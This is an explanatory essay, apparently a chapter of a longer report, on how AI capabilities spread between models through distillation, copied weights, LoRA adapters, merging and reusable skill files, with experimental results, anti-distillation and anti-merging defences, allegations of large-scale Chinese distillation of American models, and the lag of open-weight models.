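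Training changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities. It raises the first by 0.40 and lowers the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.24. The student therefore learns the right answer, and also that a correcting entry is a more plausible mistake than an investigation. Researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge".

Raising the temperature to 2 lifts the least likely answer from 1% to 7%, so it counts for more in the loss. Softer probabilities also produce smaller adjustments, which the factor τ² offsets. Softening does not always help, since Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1.

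### Learning from written answers

Companies that sell access to a model often return only text. The student's developer then treats each token the teacher wrote as correct, and the loss for that token is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave it.

If the teacher writes "will clear by itself", the student's loss is 0.69. Training pushes the first logit up by 0.50 and the other two down by 0.25 each, so this one answer does not distinguish between the two alternatives. A hundred answers might, depending on how the teacher chooses them. If it samples them according to its probabilities, about 90 will be in the first category, nine in the second and one in the third, and the student can learn the proportions. If it always gives its most likely answer, all hundred will be the same.

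Written answers make up for this with length. A page of working has hundreds of tokens, and each is an example of what to write next given everything before it. A bookkeeping service that explains how it traced a mismatch therefore gives customers far more to train a model on than one that returns only a category. An agent that works inside the customer's own software may also leave the customer a record of every step.

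### From copying style to copying ability

Early results suggested that copying posed little threat to the sellers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that open models trained on the answers of systems such as ChatGPT picked up their style and followed instructions better, but still fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, because imitation would not make up for a weak one.

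Students now start from much better base models, and teachers often write out their reasoning. Developers can also discard the teacher's failures before training. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) describes doing this with agents that operate websites. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 3,000 tasks on six sites, including a web shop, a discussion forum and a platform for managing code. An automatic judge kept the 2,322 successful attempts, and a student with 9 billion weights trained on the recorded steps.

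| Share of tasks completed | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on the same six sites | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% |
| Basic tasks on an unfamiliar business platform | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Longer tasks on that platform | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% |

On the familiar sites, the student closed about half the gap with its teacher and matched an undistilled model three times its size. On one shop task, the student spent ten steps trying filters and returned the wrong order before training, but found the right one in two steps afterward. The gain on the business platform matters more for the premise, because the teacher had never worked there during the data collection. The student had learned general ways of filling in forms and reading tables that it could use elsewhere. But on longer tasks it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

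Style also partly explains the newer successes. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that students' gains in reasoning come largely from copying how the teacher sets out its work. In their experiment, a student improved more when trained on artificial examples with a consistent layout than on the original reasoning of a stronger model. The 2023 result was therefore right that students copy style, but some of that style is more useful than that result suggested. A model that learns to write down intermediate steps will solve more problems, even if at first it imitates only their appearance.

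### Where the gains stop

The size of the student model is one limit on how much skill it can copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distilled its reasoning model R1 into several versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

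| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH, the easiest of the three tests for these models, but scores less than half as much as the teacher on the other two. Testing only on MATH would make it look as if distillation copies nearly everything. Lù and Reddy's smallest student, with 2 billion weights, also improved unevenly. It went from 3.1% to 9.2% on the familiar sites but still completed none of the longer business tasks.

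A better teacher model does not always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues had 11 teacher models each write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five student models separately on each teacher's solutions. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for four of the teachers and two of the students.

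| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 3 billion weights | Student with 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |

The small student learned more from the weakest of these teachers than from the strongest. Yang and colleagues could predict such results fairly well from how probable the student found each solution and how high it ranked the solution's tokens. The best examples were ones that the student would rarely have written itself but whose tokens still ranked high among its own candidates. It learned little from solutions it could easily have written, and solutions in a completely unfamiliar style were too hard for it to learn from. Similarly, East German factories lacked the absorptive capacity to use stolen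 plans that were too advanced for them.

In Lù and Reddy's experiment, however, the quality of the teacher mattered more than anything else they studied. A weaker Gemini model supplied more recorded steps but produced a much worse student. This may be consistent with the earlier result if a teacher has to be able to do the job properly, and beyond that point its fit with the student matters more than extra ability.

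Qwen-3-4B-Thinking is less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, but training on its answers improved the 14-billion-weight student almost as much. A rule that restricts access only to the most capable models might therefore have very little effect, at least for competition mathematics, because a buyer could train on a less capable model's answers instead.

### A scaling law for distillation

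Busbridge and colleagues studied the limits of distillation more systematically, with students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model by its loss on ordinary text, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. Their law for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

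g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁).

L₀ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

The expression in brackets in the first formula shrinks as the student grows or sees more text, so a student with unlimited size and text would reach the teacher's loss. Improving the teacher lowers L_T, which helps the student directly, but it also raises g, because a more capable teacher is harder to imitate. Past a certain point, the rise in g outweighs the drop in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size.

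A student can surpass its teacher. Some students in the experiments finished with a lower loss than their teachers, even though the formula predicts a student's loss by adding a positive amount to the teacher's. A developer can also keep training a student by other methods after distillation.

What a ban on distillation could achieve depends partly on how distillation compares with ordinary training. Given enough text or computing power, ordinary training always did at least as well. Distillation was the better choice only below a threshold of text or computing power, which grew with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. If somebody had to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student directly was more efficient.

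A company that buys a rival's answers to train its own model is using a teacher that already exists and that someone else paid for. Distillation saves the company money and time, and a perfectly enforced ban would remove that saving. But the ban would not lower the level the company could eventually reach with enough computing power and data of its own. The experiments measured prediction of ordinary web text, so they are only indirect evidence about skills such as bookkeeping, where good training data may be much harder to find.

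Training on more answers also has diminishing returns. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), two student models trained on collections of 16,500 to 88,900 examples. The first improved from 71.8% to 79.7% and the second from 77.9% to 80.6%, but the last increase in collection size added only 0.4 points for the first and 0.1 for the second. Replacing the teacher with a newer model brought the second student to 81.0%.

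Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar performance by a factor of several, though probably not ten. The reduction can be much greater on a single narrow test. The estimate rests on a few models that differ in many other ways, and models trained on another model's answers may do well on popular benchmarks without being as good in general. Even so, a reduction of that size means that selling a model's answers transfers substantial skill.

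### Defences that change the answers

A seller could try to make its answers useful to customers but useless for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general ones. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers and trained a separate copy of the student on each result.

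| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Paraphrasing, at three strengths | 63.4–69.4% | 90.2–92.7% | 8.08–8.41 |
| Wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts | 65.6–66.6% | 89.0–93.9% | 7.63–7.84 |
| Answers cut off at 512 or 1,024 tokens | 64.4–67.4% | 89.0–93.3% | 8.10–8.11 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |

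Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. The code score rose, but only by about four of the test's 164 problems. Jiang suggests that this defence works poorly for code because a working program already shows how to solve the problem.

Jiang summarises each defence by dividing the defended student's score by the undefended student's score, and treats a ratio near 1 as a failure to protect. But the paper does not give the student's score before training, so readers cannot tell from the ratio how much skill the student took from the teacher. With mild paraphrasing, for example, the student scored 66.0% in maths, compared with 67.8% without a defence, a ratio of 0.97. If the student scored 40% before training, distillation added 27.8 points and paraphrasing left 26 of them in place. If it scored 66%, distillation added only 1.8 points and paraphrasing removed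 all of them. If it scored 70%, training on the undefended answers lowered its score.

The same doubt applies to code. The student may have learned to program from the teacher despite every defence, or it may have been about as good at programming before it started learning from the teacher.

Jiang says the 31.4% is substantially worse than the student's score before training. A developer would test the new student, see that it had deteriorated and go back to the old one. A defence can therefore deprive that developer of at most the gain it would otherwise have made, which may be considerably smaller than the drop from 67.8% to 31.4%.

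Removing the teacher's reasoning also cut its own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd. The defence removes reasoning the teacher has already written, so the final answer should be as correct as before. Jiang treats the drop as harm the defence would do to honest customers, but the removal step may have deleted or garbled many of the answers, or the marking program may have failed to recognise answers that came without working. Either fault could also have lowered the student's score, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the value of written reasoning than it first appears.

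Newer defences try to avoid harming honest customers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the teacher's writing style only for customers the seller already suspects, so their defence depends on a detector they did not build. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the quality of each customer's answers unchanged but makes answers to similar questions from different accounts depend on one another, so a large collection contains less new information than the same number of independent answers would. In experiments, students trained on these answers learned less mathematics and programming. However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences lose their effect once a developer trains the student further.

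Jiang thinks the underlying difficulty is that whatever makes an answer useful to a customer also makes it useful for training. A bookkeeping service could withhold its explanations, but an accountant who has to sign off on the books may need them.

### A ban already in force

Leading American AI companies also forbid distillation in their terms of use. Customers may use the answers for purposes other than training a competing model. This is an exchange rule because it attaches a condition to a sale, and it has been in force for years in a large market. Some sellers also restrict who may buy. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

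A seller can see a customer's questions and can stop serving that customer, but it cannot see what the customer does with the answers. Jiang notes that a single question asked for distillation looks the same as any other, so sellers have to look for suspicious patterns across many questions. By the time a pattern is clear, the customer already has the answers to those questions, and closing the account does not remove them.

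The companies' own reports suggest that the ban has been broken on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of the company's terms of service, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect answers, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

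In June, Anthropic made a further allegation, attributing 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, gives this figure and points out that nobody has independently verified any of these counts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but only it can see its own traffic.

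On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made the companies' complaints an official accusation. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the sellers' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development work.

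At least one part of the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies date R1's release to early 2025, so R1 could not have been trained on those models' answers. They may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but they do not say so. The mistake does not show that the other allegations are false, though it is a reason to want the evidence behind them.

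China rejected the accusation the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the claims groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li added that the agencies provided no evidence.

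The agencies and Anthropic accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to companies using it on models whose owners forbid it, so the ministry's defence that distillation is normal does not address the specific charge. Neither government has publicly established whether the six companies broke the owners' terms.

The terms also apply only to the models whose owners impose them. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, observes that a Western developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's open Kimi model but may not use GPT or Claude the same way. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, some of Claude's skills may have reached other American companies through China.

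### How much the answers mattered

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learns from them, and several analysts doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but Moonshot and MiniMax had made much broader use of Claude. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that frontier models' answers are a good starting point for training a model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers' published research contains genuine innovations.

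These judgements fit the experiments better than the agencies' phrase "critical core" does. A student still needs a capable base model, and the gains from extra answers flatten out. Epoch AI says that learning to reason across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale trial and error, which a company has to fund on its own. But a several-fold saving in computing power would be valuable to a company with a tenth of its rivals' budget, even if most of its progress came from its own work.

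The dispute over whether the six companies distilled American models on a large scale matters less for whether rules can cap capability growth than it does for diplomacy. If they did, a ban with clear terms and well-funded enforcers failed to stop them. If they did not, they came close to the frontier mostly through their own research, which a rule about buying answers would not have affected.

A company can prevent outsiders from distilling its best model by not selling access to it, and Epoch AI thinks leading developers might do this. Customers could then neither use the model nor copy it, but the company could still build on it.

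## Copying skills as weights, adapters and skill files

A student model that learns from a teacher's answers has to rebuild the skill, and usually ends up with a weaker version. An agent with access to the stored skill can copy it without rebuilding it. The resources this takes, and whether the agent can then supply others, depend on whether the skill is stored in a model's weights, an adapter or a skill file.

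### Copying a whole model

Any computer that has a model's weights and the software to run them has a copy of the model. The copy can do whatever the original can, apart from tiny rounding differences between types of chip, and a copy of the copy is just as good.

A model with 2 trillion weights takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A 10-gigabit network connection can transfer that in just under an hour, whereas training such a model takes months on thousands of chips. Running the copy is harder than making it, because the receiver needs about 29 Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the weights at that precision. The owner's best chance of preventing copies is to guard the weights before anyone else has them.

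A full copy also brings every skill in the model, wanted or not. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has learned reconciliation and a second agent has learned cash-flow forecasting, each in its own weights. If the second agent replaces its weights with the bookkeeper's, it gains reconciliation and loses forecasting. It could keep both models and switch between them, but it would need room for both.

### Adapters

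An adapter lets an agent add one skill and keep the rest of its model. Most shared adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a model is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, write the adapted layer as

W = W₀ + BA,

where W₀ is the original grid and B and A are two much thinner ones. Training leaves W₀ alone and changes only B and A.

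If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. If B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, each has 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072 for this layer, 1/128 as many as W₀. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up about 262 kilobytes for this layer, compared with 34 megabytes for W₀.

The saving comes from restricting how the layer can change. In the smallest case, B is a single column and A a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 1), their product is

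| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 6 | 2 |

The second row is twice the first, and changing A alone cannot alter that. With 16 columns in B, the layer can change in 16 independent ways instead of one, which is often enough for a single task. In Jang and colleagues' tests on eight image-recognition tasks, a separate adapter for each task raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 88.1%.

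An adapter is useful only with the base model it was trained on, because BA specifies how much to change each weight from its starting value in W₀. An agent that runs on a different model can store the file but gains nothing from loading it.

### Merging

An agent with two adapters can load whichever one it needs, or combine them by adding their updates to the base model. Write ΔW₁ for the first adapter's BA and ΔW₂ for the second's. The merged layer is

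W = W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂,

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each update. A plain average sets both to ½. The same formula works for complete models if ΔW is the difference between a trained model and the base it started from.

Merging needs a shared base because a weight's position means little by itself. Suppose one model detects dates in its first internal unit and amounts in its second, while a separately trained model detects them in the opposite order. Both models work because each one's later layers have adapted to its own order. Averaging the two makes each unit respond partly to dates and partly to amounts, so the later layers can no longer distinguish dates from amounts. Models that start from the same base mostly keep the same order.

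Two updates can interfere with each other even when they share a base. The table shows what averaging a reconciliation adapter and a forecasting adapter does to two weights.

| | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation adapter | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Forecasting adapter | −0.20 | 0 |
| Average of the two | +0.10 | +0.15 |

Reconciliation gets a quarter of the change it needs in the first weight and half in the second. Forecasting does worse because the first weight moves in the wrong direction for it. Some merging methods reduce the damage by dropping some of the changes or resolving sign conflicts before adding the updates. An agent can also avoid interference by keeping the adapters separate, which takes little storage when each is a small fraction of the model's size.

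### An attempt to block merging

Jang and colleagues want to make merging fail because they worry that people will combine published updates into mixtures that escape the original developers' safety training or licence terms.

Two earlier defences, PaRaMS and Merge-Lock, rearrange a model's internal units. The changes cancel out when the model runs alone, but its weights no longer line up with those of other models. These defences work only if the developer releases the full weights, because an adapter alone lacks the other half of each cancelling pair. When Jang and colleagues applied two versions of Merge-Lock to adapters anyway, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to between 4% and 6%, so the adapters were useless even unmerged. PaRaMS left accuracy at 84% to 88%.

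Their own method, TRAP², builds the protection in during training. Write L(s) for the model's loss when it uses the update at strength s, so that L(1) is the loss in normal use. Training tries to make

J = L(1) − λ × (weighted average of L(s) over other values of s)

as small as possible, where λ sets how much the second term counts. The adapter therefore learns to work well at full strength and badly at any other. Averaging two adapters uses each at half strength, and averaging ten uses each at a tenth, so both kinds of merge push the protected adapter into the range where it fails.

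The protected adapters matched ordinary ones when used alone, with an average accuracy of 88.1%. On a larger model, they scored 93.7%, compared with 92.4% for unprotected adapters. Their accuracy collapsed when they were applied at other strengths. In one demonstration, Jang and colleagues merged a protected adapter for traffic signs with an ordinary one for types of car, and performance fell on both tasks.

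A marketplace could require sellers to protect adapters this way, which would make it harder to blend purchased skills into a single model. But anyone could still copy a protected adapter and use it at full strength, or switch between several. The method also deals less directly with merges that leave every adapter at full strength, because the training formula penalises only a change in the adapter's own strength. A determined buyer could also train an unprotected adapter on the protected one's answers.

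### Skill files that change models

Adapters can spread only among agents that share a base model, but any model that reads text can load a skill file. The file may still work badly on other models, since people or programs usually develop a skill file by watching one particular model use it.

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models: Qwen3-32B, the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and Claude Opus 4.6. It developed a library for each model, with general advice, specialised skills and rules for choosing among them, then gave each finished library, unchanged, to the other two models. The tests were 134 household tasks in the text-based simulation ALFWorld, 1,400 questions to answer from search results, and 280 spreadsheet tasks. The table shows results for the spreadsheet tasks, which are the closest to bookkeeping.

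| Library developed for | Qwen3-32B's score | Qwen3.5-4B's score | Claude Opus 4.6's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 22.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.9% | 27.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.4% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 23.6% | 80.7% |

All 18 transfers between models across the three benchmarks beat having no library, by 2.85 to 50 percentage points, but none beat the library developed for the receiving model. A transferred library delivered between a third and 93% of the gain from a custom one, typically about 70%.

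A fourth model, GPT-5.6-Sol, diagnosed the failures and wrote the skills in all three libraries. Qwen3.5-4B supplied only the mistakes, which helps explain how a library from such a small model could improve Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.5 points on spreadsheets. The experiment therefore measures how well instructions work for a new model when the same model writes all of them.

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) reports a similar test. GPT-5.5 wrote a skill for each task, tried it, and revised it up to three times if it failed. Four other models then used the finished files on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved.

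| Tasks solved, out of 57 | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

Every model gained from the borrowed skill files, though Kimi gained only three tasks. The choice of tasks favors the borrowed files, because each had already worked for at least one agent. The last column also has an advantage, because its scores come from up to four attempts at each task, with the best version kept, while the borrowed files seem to have had a single attempt. So the gap between 33 and 41 probably overstates how much Claude Opus 4.7 lost by using a file revised for another model.

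### Who writes the skill

In *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote its own library, so the experiment tests how well a model writes a library as well as how well the library fits the model using it. Agents looked up patient records and placed medication orders in a simulated hospital system. Each pairing of library and model had three runs. The first figure in each cell is for familiar types of task, and the second is for types the library's writer had never seen.

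| Library written by | GPT-OSS-120B's score | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% / 8.7% | 54.2% / 18.1% | 45.1% / 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% / 56.3% | 79.7% / 36.1% | 72.4% / 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6% / 57.8% | 71.4% / 41.7% | 69.3% / 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% / 77.8% | 76.6% / 71.1% | 85.4% / 80.6% |

On unfamiliar tasks, both weaker models did better with GPT-5.4's library than with their own. GPT-5.4 did worse with the weaker models' libraries than with its own, but still far better than with no library. Some results varied widely between runs, especially those for Gemini's library on unfamiliar tasks, where the standard deviation was above 30 points.

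Feng, Tang and colleagues found that a custom library always won, while Moll and colleagues found that a borrowed one sometimes did. These results are compatible because instructions work best for the model whose mistakes shaped them when the same writer produces every library, but a better writer can more than make up for a poorer fit.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also found that a skill's usefulness depended on which model wrote it. Four models made skills by packaging sequences of tool calls as code, and each model then tried all four sets. With Claude's skills, every model completed every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher. The perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability because there were only eight tasks. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would complete all eight in about one of every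 17 runs.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which GPT-4o turned records of successful tasks into short programs that were given unchanged to five other models. On 134 simulated household tasks, all five models' success rates rose, by 7 to 44 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B went from 54.5% to 98.5%, passing GPT-4o's 96.3% without the programs. On 406 tasks with realistic websites, the gains were only 0 to 9 points. The household simulation repeats a few kinds of errand, and five programs were enough for it, so its results probably overstate how easily skills would transfer in an ordinary office.

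### What copying saves

These experiments also show why an agent would rather copy a skill than develop one. Moll and colleagues' system adds a skill only after testing it on 36 trial tasks. The new version must fix more failures than it causes, and it may not break more previously successful tasks than the existing library does. Each round tests the existing library and up to four proposed changes in about 170 trial runs. The finished library averages five skills and 5,600 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text, and the receiver can copy it without repeating the trials.

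Testing accounts for most of the library's value. When Moll and colleagues accepted a single proposed change each round without testing it, GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.1% on familiar tasks, no better than with no skills. With testing, it scored 88.8%. An agent that copies a tested library therefore benefits from experiments that someone else ran.

*SKILLREVISE* reports that revising skills up to three times took about 272,000 tokens and 43 minutes of work for each additional task solved. Once the system had chosen a skill, running it used about 36,600 tokens per task, the same as working without a skill.

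### When a copied skill does harm

A skill can suit the receiver's model but not the receiver's job. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) developed separate versions of a PDF-handling skill for project managers and data scientists. Each version raised scores in its own role, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Swapping the versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries for executives, while data scientists wanted to extract data. The result is plausible, though it comes from only one skill and two roles.

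Copied skills can also fail when the software interface changes. Moll and colleagues moved their hospital skills to another medical benchmark whose tools expect commands in a different form. GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.5% there without skills and 46% to 47% with the imported ones, because the old instructions led it to write commands that the new tools could not read. The skills transferred well between two benchmarks that shared a command format. One library scored 78.1% on the benchmark it was moved to, compared with 76.9% for the library developed there.

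An agent can also do worse when it reuses its own skills. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had 11 models save skills as they worked through three benchmarks and retrieve the most relevant ones for later tasks. Skills that summarised a whole task lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and by 4.1 when written as code. Skills that covered one step of a task raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. In the worst case, on a benchmark of everyday apps, GPT-OSS-120B's success fell from 27.3% to 1.0% when it used its own whole-task code.

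A record of reconciling a bakery's March accounts contains many details that don't apply to a garage's June accounts, while a note on matching a payment to an invoice applies to both. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues turned this idea into a score by multiplying how closely a skill matched actual tasks by how evenly its relevance spread across them. Neither measure predicted success alone, but the product did. An agent could use the score to screen skill files before trying them, since calculating it requires only the skills and descriptions of the tasks.

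Faults can also accumulate when one skill relies on another. When Chen and colleagues let skills call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. In one failure, a simple skill for looking up dog breeds returned a blank field, which crashed the skill that used its output and then the encyclopedia-writing skill that called that one. An agent that builds on copied skills inherits their bugs, including some that the original owner never noticed.

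### Large libraries

If copying skills takes almost no effort, an agent may collect more of them than it can use well. In Feng, Tang and colleagues' experiment, giving a model its whole library worked worse than choosing one specialised skill for each task in eight of nine comparisons, and tied in the ninth. The average drop was about four points. The text of each skill was the same in both conditions, so the extra material must have caused the drop, even though no library had more than seven specialised skills.

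Guo and colleagues report a much larger effect, but it is harder to interpret because their comparison doesn't separate the number of skills from their quality. An agent with five carefully combined skills completed 99.3% of the household tasks, while one with 43 skills, each drawn from a single past task, completed 53.0%. The 43 skills overlapped, which made it hard to pick the right one, but they were also worse than the five.

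Removing bad skills seems to matter more than keeping the number small. When Feng, Tang and colleagues stopped their system from retiring skills whose results had declined, scores fell by an average of 9.7 points. These libraries were all much smaller than the public marketplaces, where selection could be much harder.

### Costs and ceilings

Most of these problems delay capability growth without capping it. An agent whose score falls after it loads a file can delete the file. It can also keep one PDF skill for summaries and another for data, rewrite commands for a new interface, or store a thousand skills and load only one. Each remedy requires testing, which takes a lot of work when nobody can check automatically whether a job went well. A market full of poor skills could therefore slow learning considerably, but agents that keep only what works would still improve.

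The receiver's own model comes closer to setting a ceiling, because a skill file can supply a missing procedure but the model still has to carry it out. Qwen3.5-4B completed 28.9% of the spreadsheet tasks with the best library made for it, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 56.8% with no library. Qwen3.6-Plus solved only 11 of the 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, even with GPT-5.5's instructions.

Some jobs also contain little that a skill file can capture. In Moll and colleagues' tests outside medicine, skills added 28 points on household tasks and 21 in a web shop, both settings where the same situations recur. They added less than one point on open-ended tasks in a computer's operating system, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

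Exchange rules set neither of these limits. An agent held back by a small model can move to a larger one if it can get the weights and the chips to run them. The highest capability level in the population is even less affected, because the most capable agents already have the strongest models.

### Passing a skill on

None of these experiments sent a skill through a long chain of agents. There is little to test if the file stays unchanged, since the tenth copy has the same contents as the first. If agents revise the skill along the way, it may get better or worse, and agents had already revised most of the skills in use in the experiment by Jha and colleagues.

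An agent can pass on a skill it can't use well itself. Qwen3.6-Plus gained little from GPT-5.5's skill files, but it could forward them intact to Claude Opus 4.7, which would gain much more. Unlike a person, who can't teach a craft without having mastered it, a weak software agent can pass skills between two strong ones that aren't allowed to exchange them directly.

Merged adapters are a partial exception. The receiver can copy the merged model exactly, but the next agent may be unable to recover the original skills from the blend.

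| What the agent copies | What it loses | What it needs | Whether it can pass the skill on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Nothing | Enough chips to run the model | Yes, exactly |
| An adapter | Nothing, on the same base model | The base model | Yes, exactly |
| Several adapters merged into one | Part of each skill where the updates conflict | A base model that all the adapters share | Yes, but only as a blend |
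| A skill file | Some of the benefit, if the file suits another model, role or interface | A model that can follow the file, and compatible tools | Yes, exactly, even if it cannot use the skill |
| A model's answers, through distillation | An amount that depends on the student and the training data | Many answers, and computing power for training | Yes, as answers or as the student's weights |

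## What exchange rules do change: delay, gaps between agents and variety

Since weights and skill files can pass intact from one agent to another, a rule that slows copying mostly affects when other agents get a skill. The delay can matter a great deal because it affects how long defenders have to prepare for a dangerous skill and how far the best agents stay ahead of the rest. Slowing copying can also affect what agents discover, sometimes in the opposite direction from what a regulator wants.

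### How long a lead lasts

The best-measured example of delay is the lag between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the weights came out. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

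| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

When a new open-weight model takes the lead, its lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models but was 93 days behind.

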